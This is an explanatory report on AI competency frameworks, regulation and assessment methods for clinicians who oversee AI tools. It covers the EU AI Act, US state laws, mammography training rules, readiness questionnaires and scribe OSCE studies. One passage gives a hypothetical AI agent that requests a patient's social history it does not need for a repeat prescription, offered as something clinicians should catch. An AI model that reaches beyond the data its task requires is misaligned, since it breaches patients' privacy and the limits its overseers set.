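Hunt and colleagues checked whether the opinion pieces had distorted the result by removing them. All 37 competencies remained, and the ranking of the domains hardly changed (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). However, 33 of the 170 learning objectives, including nine of the 33 on critical appraisal, had no support in the remaining 30 publications. The check shows that opinion writers and other authors list similar things, but not that the list is right, because 19 of the 30 publications were surveys, curriculum proposals or Delphi studies. Hunt and colleagues describe their list as a synthesis of proposals and not a validated framework.

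Hunt and colleagues also found that objectives about using AI with patients often drew on critical appraisal, which in turn often drew on theory. They therefore suggest teaching the three together. Students could interpret a tool's output in a case, identify its limitations and explain them to a patient. This would also limit theory to what students need for the case, a sensible compromise in the dispute over how much theory clinicians should learn. But the connections come from how authors write objectives, so they are not evidence that students learn better when the three are taught together.

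### Why agreement is not evidence of safer care

A Delphi study measures whether people agree that an ability matters. To find out whether the ability makes care safer, researchers would have to train some clinicians in it and compare them with untrained clinicians, first on cases with seeded errors and eventually on patient outcomes. Simoni and colleagues state that their study does not show that learning the competencies improves clinical reasoning, patient safety or outcomes.

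Experts can agree on advice that is only partly right. In experiments, having clinicians form their own opinion before looking at the AI's also led them to reject some good suggestions. A panel would probably endorse this approach because it sounds prudent, and more rating rounds would not reveal the drawback unless a panel member already knew of it.

Simoni and colleagues cite an international Delphi study on digital health competencies with 211 experts from 79 countries. A panel that large is much less likely to reflect the habits of one medical school, but its members may still share an untested belief.

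Agreement between frameworks is also weaker evidence than it appears, because their authors read one another's work. Simoni's students studied articles on AI in medical education before proposing their objectives, and Cai and colleagues built their draft partly from earlier proposals. Simoni and colleagues point out that Hunt's seven domains match their own seven competencies, but some of the match may come from shared reading, which could also lead both groups to the same mistakes.

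Consensus is still useful because medical schools have to teach something before the trials are finished, and a shared list saves each school from writing its own. It is also a reasonable way to answer questions that are partly about values, such as whether a doctor should tell a patient that AI helped with a diagnosis, provided the people affected take part. Measuring patients' reactions in a trial would not settle what doctors owe them. Simoni and colleagues list the absence of patients from their panel as a limitation.

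### The main frameworks compared

In the United States, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) has developed a national set of competencies, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. The project page describes a literature review, drafting by a volunteer working group, and feedback through a modified Delphi process and focus groups. The AAMC chose the working group from people who answered an open call. This reaches people beyond the researchers' own contacts, but volunteers are probably more interested in AI than the average doctor. The AAMC planned to publish the final report in autumn 2026, and AI now appears in its *New and Emerging Areas in Medicine Competency Series*.

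The Quebec framework comes from the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal (CHUM), a large teaching hospital. CHUM's *Guidebook on the Competency Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) describes 18 months of work that involved patients and more than 30 specialists and drew on about 20 comparable frameworks, some 200 publications and a survey of about 100 learners. The framework has 16 competencies in four layers. From the innermost outward, the layers cover mindsets such as scientific thinking, human abilities such as social intelligence, specific knowledge such as data literacy, and work alongside AI systems, which includes a competency called "AI Oversight".

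In *From Agents to Governance*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of skill for clinicians who use LLMs. They pay particular attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as looking up a patient's record and calculating a risk score, without waiting for a person at each step. The article is a viewpoint based on their reading of the literature, and they have not yet tested the tiers with an expert panel.

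A UK white paper criticises the existing frameworks and offers another. According to a summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical competency in the age of AI*, the paper reviewed 445 studies and 23 frameworks, including one from the health service in England. It concluded that the abilities most important for patient safety, including appraising AI recommendations, detecting biased output and escalating problems, appear mostly as "awareness statements" for frontline staff.

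| Framework | For whom | Levels | Main content | Provision for assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC, US | Medical students, residents and practising physicians | Covers all stages of a medical career | AI concepts, ethics and law, use and evaluation of tools, teamwork | Intended to guide feedback on performance during training |
| CHUM, Quebec | Everyone in health care, including managers and patients | Four layers, independent of job titles | 16 competencies, each with about three target behaviours | Examples of each behaviour, but no tests or pass levels |
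| Cao and colleagues, China and US | Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and allied health professionals | Three tiers: frontline users, expert users and leaders | Safe use of LLMs, evaluation of systems, governance | A sample observable behaviour for each skill |
| White paper summarised by Patient Safety Learning, UK | Practising clinicians | Three career stages | Technical understanding, critical appraisal, equity, safety governance, professional identity | Aims to describe abilities that can be assessed |
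| Cai and colleagues, Singapore | Medical professionals and students | Four levels of Miller's pyramid | Six dimensions, from patient-centred care to generative AI | Reports, coding tasks and group projects with scoring guides |
| Simoni and colleagues, Spain | Medical students | Recommended year of study | Seven competencies, 37 learning objectives | None tested |
| McGrath and colleagues, US | Medical students, residents and practising physicians | Three stages of medical education | Practical skills, attitudes and knowledge | A readiness questionnaire in the pilot course |

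The frameworks cover many of the same topics but differ in how precisely they describe what a clinician should do. Suppose an AI tool drafts a discharge summary with the wrong dose of a blood thinner. Under the Navarra objectives, a student should think critically about AI-generated information and assess its accuracy. Cai and colleagues expect the clinician to verify the output before using it in patient care. Cao and colleagues expect the clinician to find and correct the error by checking the draft against the patient's laboratory results and trusted guidelines.

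Only the last of these describes what a supervisor should look for, but it doesn't specify how many wrong doses a clinician may miss and still pass. A framework can reasonably leave that to examiners, but until someone sets a limit, two hospitals could use the same framework and hold their staff to very different standards.

CHUM's competency in AI oversight is broader and involves verifying results, identifying unexpected harms and intervening immediately to prevent problems. One example is reacting "to the slightest doubt". That is sensible in a pilot project with plenty of staff, but on an ordinary ward it could lead nurses to reject a lot of correct AI advice. The guidebook describes its outermost layer as "emergent and predictive", so CHUM may well revise this part as hospitals gain experience. Most of the other 15 competencies, such as creativity or an entrepreneurial mindset, concern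 adopting AI in an organisation more than checking its output.

Cai and colleagues are more precise, but some of their expectations go beyond oversight. At the third level of technical proficiency, a learner performs basic programming tasks, and at the fourth, a clinician develops AI solutions for health care needs. One of the hospital administrators they consulted wanted clinicians to be able to lead AI projects, though not to become coders. These expectations suit the translators and developers described earlier better than most clinicians.

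Their example assessments also fall short of the *does* level, the top of Miller's pyramid, which concerns what clinicians do with real patients. The task they give for generative AI at that level is a group project to design an AI solution, for instance for documentation, with steps for validating its output. A student could do well on this project and still sign AI-drafted notes later without reading them.

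### Differences by role and career stage

Some frameworks divide competencies by stage of training. Simoni and colleagues recommend teaching 12 of their 37 objectives in the first year, including how AI systems learn, how to write prompts for studying and how to recognise errors. They assign another 19 to the clinical or final years, including checking AI output in clinical practice, telling patients about its use and responding to patients who bring information from an AI tool. This order makes sense because the later objectives depend on clinical experience.

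McGrath and colleagues also found that AI education relied on short courses without later reinforcement and favoured procedural specialties, leaving generalists with less training. They therefore propose teaching about AI at every stage from medical school to continuing education. A doctor who qualified in 2010, for example, needs a way to learn what first-year students now learn.

Seniority is a poor guide to how well a clinician can use AI. A new resident may know far more about LLMs than a consultant with 25 years' experience of treating heart failure. A framework based on career stage is useful for planning courses, but a hospital should not assume that a senior doctor has already mastered the earlier stages.

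Cao and colleagues instead divide skills into three tiers by role. Every clinician needs the first tier, which covers writing prompts, supervising agents, verifying output, protecting privacy and telling patients when AI is involved. The second tier is for a smaller group of expert users who evaluate whole systems. For example, they might use a table of a diagnostic tool's right and wrong answers to judge whether it misses too many cases to be used in a screening programme. The third tier is for leaders who write policies and decide when to change or withdraw a tool.

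Their example for the third tier shows why the roles need to connect. A hospital uses an agent to write discharge summaries and requires at least 95% accuracy. After the hospital changes its template for clinical notes, accuracy drops below that level. The director of clinical informatics returns to the previous version of the software while technicians repair the new one. If the supplier's system does not allow this, staff switch the agent off and write the summaries themselves. A ward doctor could not organise this response, but might be the first to notice that the summaries had got worse.

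The first tier is demanding. In one example, an agent processing a repeat prescription requests the patient's social history, and the clinician should recognise that the agent does not need it and refuse. That is a reasonable expectation if the software displays the request. Cao and colleagues also want frontline clinicians to be aware of an agent's permissions and monitor its steps, which they can do only if their employer buys software that shows both.

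The same skill can lead to different actions in different professions. Cao and colleagues note that refusing an agent's action depends on a person's scope of practice and their permissions in the electronic record. A doctor who sees that an agent has prepared an unsuitable prescription might cancel it, while a nurse without the authority to cancel it would hold the dose and call the prescriber. An assessor who counted only cancelled prescriptions would wrongly fail the nurse.

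Dividing skills by role also risks teaching frontline staff that bias exists without teaching them what to do about it, which the white paper objects to. Cao and colleagues place bias detection in the second tier, so that ordinary clinicians do not have to interpret statistics for different patient groups. This seems realistic, since a single clinician rarely sees enough cases to detect a difference between groups. The two positions are compatible if expert users analyse the figures and tell frontline staff what they mean in practice. For the sepsis score described earlier, a triage nurse would not need to calculate sensitivity by age, but would need to know that the score misses more cases in young adults.

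Small hospitals may have nobody to do that analysis. Cao and colleagues concede that the committees needed for the third tier may be feasible only in well-resourced academic centres, and that poorer countries would need a different version. Teachers may need help too, and the AAMC offers a separate set of competencies for educators at any level of skill with AI, Pylman's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies for Medical Educators* (2025).

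### Under-reliance and system failures

The frameworks cover over-reliance more thoroughly than under-reliance. Several of the Navarra objectives mention over-reliance, but none describes rejecting correct advice. The same is true of the observable behaviours that Cai and colleagues list. A student could meet all of these expectations by distrusting everything an AI tool produces. Yet in several of the experiments described earlier, rejecting good advice was the more harmful mistake. A simple extra objective could require clinicians to change their decision, and be able to explain why, when a tool disagrees with them and the evidence supports the tool.

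Simoni and colleagues note that their framework also omits topics covered in literature published since they collected their data. These include planning for times when AI is unavailable or unreliable, managing confidence and uncertainty, and how AI changes the way clinicians monitor their own thinking. As far as they know, nobody has turned these topics into explicit learning outcomes that an examiner could assess. They recommend that schools review the framework regularly because AI changes quickly. Their panel finished its work in January 2025, when the LLMs in common use included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now far behind the best available.

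## Who requires clinicians to be competent with AI?

The frameworks described so far are mostly advice. The rules that bind clinicians and their employers are less detailed. Some extend the clinician's general duty of safe practice to AI. Others require organisations to train their staff and choose suitable people to oversee AI tools. Regulators tend to examine an organisation's records, or one clinician's conduct after a complaint, and seldom test whether a clinician can catch a tool's mistakes.

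### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them professionally. Hospitals and GPs who run a practice alone are deployers, but employed doctors and nurses are not, so the Act leaves their competence to the employer.

Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must take account of what staff already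 know, where they use the tool and on whom. They must also cover people who work on the organisation's behalf, such as agency nurses. The legislators made the change mainly to reduce the burden on employers, particularly small ones.

Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists an hour's teaching on a lung nodule program, and half of them still believe the program can rule nodules out. An inspector could have argued under the old wording that their AI literacy was insufficient, but under the new wording the hospital can cite the course in its defence.

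*AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that employers need no standardised course or outside certificate, and that the authorities will not routinely check their measures in advance. It advises employers to record what they taught, for how long and to whom, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. An attendance list may therefore help a hospital defend itself, but it is poor evidence that staff learned to oversee the tool.

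The consequences for an employer that does nothing are less clear. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act sets no fine of its own for breaching Article 4. However, the amended Act requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement", and 9am.works quotes guidance from the European Commission that national authorities would enforce the article from 2 August 2026 and could impose penalties. A hospital's legal risk depends largely on its national law.

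Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but cover only high-risk AI. In health care, this mainly means AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, as well as systems for emergency triage. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. The experiments give little reason to expect an on-screen warning to be enough for this, since wrong advice has misled even physicians with training in AI.

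Employers have the duty that comes closest to requiring competence in oversight. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is better than requiring training alone, because a nurse who spots a wrong triage score cannot protect the patient without the authority to change it. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

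Article 26 does not define "necessary competence" or set an examination or pass level. The Commission has to write guidelines on the article, which may make the requirement more precise. Until then, each hospital has to decide what its overseers should be able to do and be ready to justify that decision to an inspector.

Neither article applies yet. The Omnibus postponed both to 2 December 2027 for triage systems and other uses on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an old model, so a private clinic that buys an unchanged nodule program in 2029 might have no duty under Article 26 to choose a competent overseer. Suppliers update their algorithms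 often, so how long a system stays exempt depends on which updates count as significant.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some requirements for devices where medical device law already gives equal protection. The requirements it can limit include the manufacturer's duty to design for oversight (Article 14), but not the hospital's duty to find competent people (Article 26).

A general-purpose chatbot is usually not classed as high-risk, because its supplier does not offer it for a medical purpose. If a GP asks one about a patient's chest pain, normally only Article 4 would apply, even though such advice is among the hardest AI output to check. Employers must still comply with that article when a clinician is involved. The Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, summarised the Commission's view that AI literacy matters more for humans in the loop, because they need to understand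 what they oversee.

### United States: medical boards, states and accreditors

In the United States, the states license doctors. The FDA clears medical devices but generally does not regulate how doctors use them. It cleared qXR-LN, a program that detects lung nodules, for physicians who regularly read chest X-rays, but it does not check that a hospital's users fit that description.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the licensing boards, published guidance in 2024 called *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the guidance, doctors are responsible for their use of AI and should apply their own judgment to its output. The guidance does not bind doctors by itself, but a board can use it when deciding whether a doctor's conduct fell short of existing professional duties. The board would probably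 become involved only after a complaint, and would then examine one decision rather than the doctor's general ability.

Some states have gone further and written human review into law:

- **Texas** has, since September 2025, required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, to the standard that the state medical board sets for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use it.
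- **Illinois** forbids therapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.
- **California** requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

These laws require review but leave its quality mostly to professional standards. A doctor in California who skims a message and misses a wrong dose has arguably still "read and reviewed" it, so the patient gets neither a disclaimer nor a proper check. The laws also treat a licence as enough to make someone a capable reviewer, which the experiments on wrong advice call into question.

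Hospitals can also volunteer for outside review. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and health-system group, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe it as non-binding and list governance, privacy, reporting of safety events and assessment of bias among its themes. The Joint Commission then launched a certification for hospitals and health systems in 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

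According to the billing company Coronis Health, the certification standards cover five areas, the last of which is transparency, education and training. MedWrench reports that hospitals face no penalty for going without the certificate and can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman says the programme assesses an organisation's governance and practices and does not certify individual AI products.

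Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification, after a review that included its staff training. It says every tool "gets traced like a hospital survey", according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). In an ordinary survey, Joint Commission inspectors follow a patient's route through the hospital and question the staff they meet. Questioning staff about AI in this way could reveal that a nurse has never heard of a tool's limits, which a training register would not show, but it would not measure how many wrong alerts that nurse accepts in a month.

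AI education for clinicians remains largely voluntary. Knowledgespeak's *AMA adopts new policy to expand AI literacy* describes a plan by the American Medical Association (AMA) to distribute model learning objectives and widen access to courses, but the association cannot compel schools or doctors to use them. The body that accredits US residencies organises training around broad competencies, such as learning from one's own practice. Programmes can include AI oversight under these competencies, but have much freedom over how thoroughly to cover it. States could act faster, because many already require continuing education in specific subjects such as opioid prescribing.

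### Licensing, liability and the AMA's position

The AMA has argued for much of 2026 that AI must stay under physicians' control. A June 2026 resolution commits AMA leaders to seek laws requiring AI tools to "be used at the direction of the treating physician" (quoted in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine*, 2026). The same package called for transparency and audits wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the association issued a framework in August that keeps doctors central to care.

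On licensing, the AMA's *Resolution* (2026), a proposal submitted in March, sought model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". By November the association had a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, according to the headline of its *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* (2026). A related AMA press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguishes a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. The question is practical because Utah already lets AI refill some prescriptions.

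In October, Bruce (2026) reported on the AMA's framework for AI agents in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The AMA sensibly wants evidence before an AI system receives clinical authority, but it does not hold physicians to the same standard. Their authority to supervise the system would come with the medical licence, yet few physicians in the AMA's own survey reported much training in AI. The AMA also represents physicians, who stand to lose work and status if AI is allowed to act alone. Its case for physician oversight would be stronger if it asked physicians to show that they can supervise AI.

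The AMA wants clearer rules on who is liable when AI contributes to harm, and published a framework on this in October, *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*. Currently, a US court hearing a malpractice claim generally asks whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given in the same situation. This tests the doctor's competence in a single case, years after the care was given, and only if a patient is harmed and sues.

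Fear of liability may also lead doctors to rely too little on AI, which did more harm than relying on it too much in several experiments. If an AI tool recommends an unusual treatment, a doctor who follows the advice and turns out to be wrong must defend departing from normal practice. Ignoring the advice and giving the usual treatment is easier to defend, even if the AI was right and the patient does badly. This incentive could reverse as AI becomes routine. Once most radiologists use a program to detect nodules, a lawyer can ask why one radiologist dismissed a nodule it had correctly marked.

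Clear liability rules could improve oversight by assigning responsibility to people who can act on it. It would be fair to hold a ward doctor responsible for signing a discharge summary without reading it, but not for an unannounced software update or a clinic schedule that left 20 seconds to check each note.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

UK regulators rely mainly on duties that predate clinical AI. In *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, requires them to be competent in all aspects of their work and to recognise the limits of their competence. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's code places similar duties on nurses. These standards apply to the use of AI as they do to other tools, and clinicians who seriously breach them can lose their registration.

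UK doctors have to renew their licence every five years, largely on the basis of annual appraisals. These appraisals provide a regular opportunity to examine how doctors oversee AI, which a complaints system does not. For example, an appraiser could ask how a GP checks an ambient scribe's notes, but whether the subject comes up depends on the GP and the appraiser.

Care providers in England must deploy enough suitably qualified and competent staff, and the Care Quality Commission inspects them. DCB0160, a national standard for health software, requires organisations to manage the clinical risks of the systems they introduce and to appoint a clinical safety officer. This officer must be a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management. For the clinicians who use these systems, providers have only the general duty to deploy competent staff.

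The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) and the national boards for doctors, nurses and other health professions have published guidance on how existing codes of conduct apply to AI. Practitioners remain accountable for the care they give and must apply human judgment to AI output. Ahpra also expects them to understand enough about a tool, including its intended use and limitations, to use it safely, and to check the accuracy of notes that an AI scribe drafts. This is more specific than the British code, and a doctor who had never looked up a tool's intended use would struggle to defend using it. But Ahpra, too, relies on practitioners to judge their own understanding, and it usually learns of their misjudgments through complaints.

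### A stricter model: mammography

US law already requires training on specific technology in mammography. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a physician must have at least eight hours of training in a new type of mammography before interpreting its images independently. For example, a radiologist trained on two-dimensional mammograms needed eight hours on tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, before reading those scans alone. Similar rules apply to the technologists who take the images and the physicists who test the machines.

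Each facility must keep proof of its staff's qualifications for inspectors, who normally visit every year, and it cannot lawfully operate without a certificate. Proof of the eight hours shows only that a physician attended the course. But the rules also require physicians to read at least 960 mammograms every two years, and facilities to compare positive readings with biopsy results and analyse the outcomes for each physician. These analyses may therefore reveal a physician who attended the course but learned little.

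| Rule | Who bears the duty | What it demands | What anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers, including hospitals | Support for staff's AI literacy | Measures taken, if an authority asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from 2027 or 2028) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | The employer's arrangements; no set test |
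| Texas law on AI in diagnosis | Practitioner | Review of AI-created records, and disclosure | Conduct, mainly after a complaint |
| Joint Commission certification | Organisations that volunteer | Governance, monitoring and staff training | The organisation's practices |
| *Good medical practice*, UK | Doctor | Competence in all aspects of work | Appraisals and complaints |
| US mammography rules | Facility and its staff | Eight hours on each new modality, and continuing experience | Training records, and results for each reader |

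The mammography rules define a modality as a technology for taking X-rays of the breast, so they do not seem to cover software that interprets the images. A radiologist needs eight hours of training before reading tomosynthesis scans, but apparently needs none before using an AI program on the same scans. Yet in the NHS experiment, using a program made readers much worse at catching the cancers it missed. That effect is large enough to justify some training before first use, if a course can reduce it.

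Mammography was easier to regulate because it has one main task, a limited number of certified facilities, and a biopsy result that often reveals whether the reader was right. A GP may use an LLM for 30 different kinds of question in a week and never learn which answers were wrong. The regulatory approach used for mammography suits imaging programs and perhaps risk scores, but would be hard to extend to general chatbots.

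### Should clinicians need an AI credential?

A separate credential would require clinicians to pass an assessment in AI oversight before using AI tools, or at least the riskier ones. Supporters can point out that general duties have not produced much training, and that clinicians are poor judges of what they have missed. A credential would also give small practices a standard they could not develop alone, and patients would know that their clinicians had been assessed.

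The American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine offers voluntary certificates to clinicians, and US physicians can choose to become board certified in clinical informatics, the specialty concerned with health data and software. Board certification suits people who evaluate tools for a whole hospital, but it would be far too much to ask of everyone who signs an AI-drafted note.

One argument against a universal credential is that AI tools vary widely. Judging a mark on an X-ray and noticing that an AI scribe has left out the contraceptive pill are largely separate skills, so a single exam would have to test both or cover only general principles. Tools also change quickly. A doctor certified in 2023 on the weaknesses of GPT-4 would now distrust newer models for the wrong reasons. The wound care experiments also suggest that clinical knowledge may matter more than AI knowledge.

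A credential could also become a formality. Since 2023, most US clinicians who register to prescribe controlled drugs have had to tick a box affirming that they completed eight hours of training on addiction. A similar box for AI would be easy to introduce but would not show whether a doctor can catch errors. It might do harm if hospitals and suppliers used the credential to blame a "qualified" clinician for failures that began with a bad tool or an impossible workload.

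Hospitals already grant doctors privileges, meaning permission to carry out particular procedures, and many ask surgeons to complete simulations and supervised cases before operating with a robot. A hospital could treat a high-risk AI tool the same way and have clinicians work through cases with deliberately inserted errors before they use it on patients. It could repeat the exercise after a major update and skip it for tools whose mistakes are minor or obvious.

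This seems a better use of effort than a general certificate, because it tests clinicians with the tool they will use and can include cases in which the tool is right and they are wrong. It would also help a European hospital show what it meant by "necessary competence" under Article 26. The main difficulty is preparing the cases and keeping them current, which a rural hospital with two radiologists is unlikely to manage without a shared set from a professional body or regulator.

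## How is competence tested with questionnaires, examinations and simulated cases?

A hospital that wants proof of competence before clinicians use a risky AI tool needs a test that can provide it, but most researchers so far have only asked people how much they know. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians and AI, covers 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge of AI. Participants rated themselves in 66 of these studies, and researchers counted correct answers in only ten. Self-ratings don't meet even the lowest level of Miller's pyramid, *knows*, which requires people to demonstrate their knowledge.

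### Readiness questionnaires

Medical schools in several countries have used the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale, or MAIRS-MS. To build it, Karaca, Çalışkan and Demir (*Medical artificial intelligence readiness scale for medical students (MAIRS-MS)*, 2021) invited 94 people from medicine, computing, law and ethics, including medical students, to list what a student needs to be ready for AI. The 75 who replied supplied 220 phrases, which the researchers and other reviewers reduced to 27 statements. Students rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

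The researchers then sent the statements to students at a Turkish university, and 568 responded. They applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike, and dropped five statements that did not fit clearly into one group. The other 22 formed four groups, or factors, and this structure fitted the answers of 329 students at a second university acceptably well.

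| Factor | Statements | Example | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 8 | "I can explain how AI systems are trained" | 0.83 |
| Ability | 8 | Being able to choose the right AI application for a problem | 0.77 |
| Vision | 3 | "I can explain the limitations of AI technology" | 0.72 |
| Ethics | 3 | Being able to follow legal rules on AI in healthcare | 0.63 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the statements in a group, with 1 as the maximum. It was 0.88 for the whole questionnaire, which is good, but students who overrate themselves on every statement answer as consistently as students who judge themselves accurately. Karaca and colleagues did not compare the scores with measured ability, because they knew of no established measure to use. One of the eight "ability" statements is about finding AI valuable, and an enthusiastic but careless student would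 agree with it.

*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* rates the evidence for the questionnaire's structure and consistency as strong, but the evidence for its content validity (whether the statements cover the right things) is limited. *Psychometric evaluation of Persian version of medical artificial intelligence readiness scale* reports a version with 20 statements, while *Psychometric properties of the persian version of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale* keeps all 22, so total scores from the two Persian versions are not comparable.

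Karaca and colleagues accurately say that their questionnaire measures "perceived readiness". *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* describes an adapted version as measuring "competence", although students still rate their own ability to spot biased data or explain why a recommendation does not suit a patient. The Chinese validation, *Translation and psychometric validation of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale (MAIRS-MS)*, warns against treating scores as definitive indicators of competence.

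People are poor judges of their own AI skills. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) cites research in which self-rated and measured AI literacy were uncorrelated or only weakly correlated. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between self-rated and measured literacy, and *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review and meta-analysis, found limited agreement in studies that measured both. This research covers AI users in general. Clinicians may differ, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that they do.

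Self-rating is still useful for some purposes. *Beyond AI Literacy* recommends it for finding out what people want to learn, how confident they are and whether they think they have improved. A teacher who also has a test result can show an overconfident student the gap between the two. Without a test, a change in self-ratings after a course is hard to interpret. Students may rate themselves higher because the subject now feels familiar, or lower because they have discovered how much they did not know.

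Medical schools nevertheless judge many of their AI courses by students' readiness. *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum* (Morales-Cevallos, Vique López and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, of which seven had readiness as the main outcome and two had performance. Neither performance study tested how well students oversee AI. In one, GPT-4 marked students' examination notes, and in the other, an AI tutor taught simulated surgery. The review lists one of the readiness studies, by Karaca and colleagues, as having a "positive" effect, although they developed a questionnaire and tested no teaching.

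### Written tests

Tests of actual knowledge are less common. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a 2024 review found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of them based on performance. Researchers have since developed GLAT, a multiple-choice test on generative AI. Multiple-choice tests are quick to mark, and two markers will give the same score. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a bank of at least 50 questions, mostly with a single correct answer, on AI's principles, uses, risks and rules.

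How much such a test reveals depends on its questions. A student can memorise the definition of positive predictive value and still misread an alert. A better question would give a sepsis tool's sensitivity and specificity and the share of patients on the ward who have sepsis, then ask what a nurse should do when the alarm sounds. That tests the second level of the pyramid, *knows how*, and requires no knowledge of how the tool was built.

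Licensing examinations already test some of the skills needed to oversee AI tools. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) covers biostatistics and the interpretation of medical studies, and a doctor who can work out the predictive value of a blood test can do the same for an AI alert. A live test of oversight would be harder to add, because the USMLE has had no in-person clinical skills examination since 2021. However, its last part includes computer simulations in which candidates order tests and treatments for a virtual patient, and these could include advice from an AI tool. In the UK, medical schools examine clinical skills in person as part of the national licensing assessment, so they could add a station on overseeing AI.

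Gong and colleagues would assess attitudes with situational judgement tests, in which students read about a difficult situation, such as a patient questioning an AI-assisted diagnosis, and choose or rate possible responses. These tests can show whether students recognise the professional response, but not whether they would give it at the end of a long clinic. Students also quickly learn which answer examiners want.

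*Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI outputs?* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes the written test closest to real oversight. In January 2024, 148 final-year students at Imperial College London received ten questions from past examinations, along with GPT-3.5's answers, half of which were wrong. They had to decide whether each answer was correct and explain how they knew. On the median question, 61% of students judged the answer correctly.

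On the question about jaundice, 56% of students gave the right verdict, but 25% did so with a vague or inaccurate reason. A student who guesses between two verdicts will be right half the time, and asking for reasons exposes some of the guesses.

The students mostly credited pathology and case-based teaching with helping them judge the answers, rather than anything they had learned about AI. Waldock and colleagues agree that doctors need to know the subject before they can appraise an LLM's answer. This makes exam results hard to interpret, because a student who accepts a wrong answer about jaundice may trust AI too much or may not know enough about jaundice. Only a comparable set of questions without AI answers would help examiners tell which.

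### Observed exercises

At the third level of the pyramid, *shows how*, an examiner watches the candidate work. Medical schools usually do this with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of timed stations, often with actors as patients. Few published pilots have candidates oversee AI in an OSCE. Most of the recent work that combines OSCEs with AI uses the AI to write stations or mark candidates.

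The clearest exception is a Yale study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which included all 104 first-year students at their OSCE in May 2025. Each student took a full history and examined a simulated patient at two 45-minute stations, then wrote up the second case within 48 hours. An ambient scribe drafted a separate note from the recording. Forty-seven students volunteered to review that draft and submit a revised note.

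Eight fourth-year students marked the notes with a checklist called QNOTE. They scored ten elements, such as medications and plan of care, by rating the parts of each as fully acceptable (100), partially acceptable (50) or unacceptable (0). They practised on three sample notes and discussed their differences in a 75-minute meeting. The target was an intraclass correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 means that differences in scores come entirely from the notes, not the markers. The article does not report the figure they achieved. Only one marker scored each note, so a harsh or lenient marker would have directly affected a student's result.

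Seeing the AI draft changed scores little. The largest difference was in the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came, where the average score fell from 69 to 60. The checklist required this section to give the duration of the symptoms, but only eight of the 47 AI drafts did, and Talwalkar and colleagues think some students copied the omission. That would be a small, naturally occurring case of over-reliance, but with ten elements to compare, one difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

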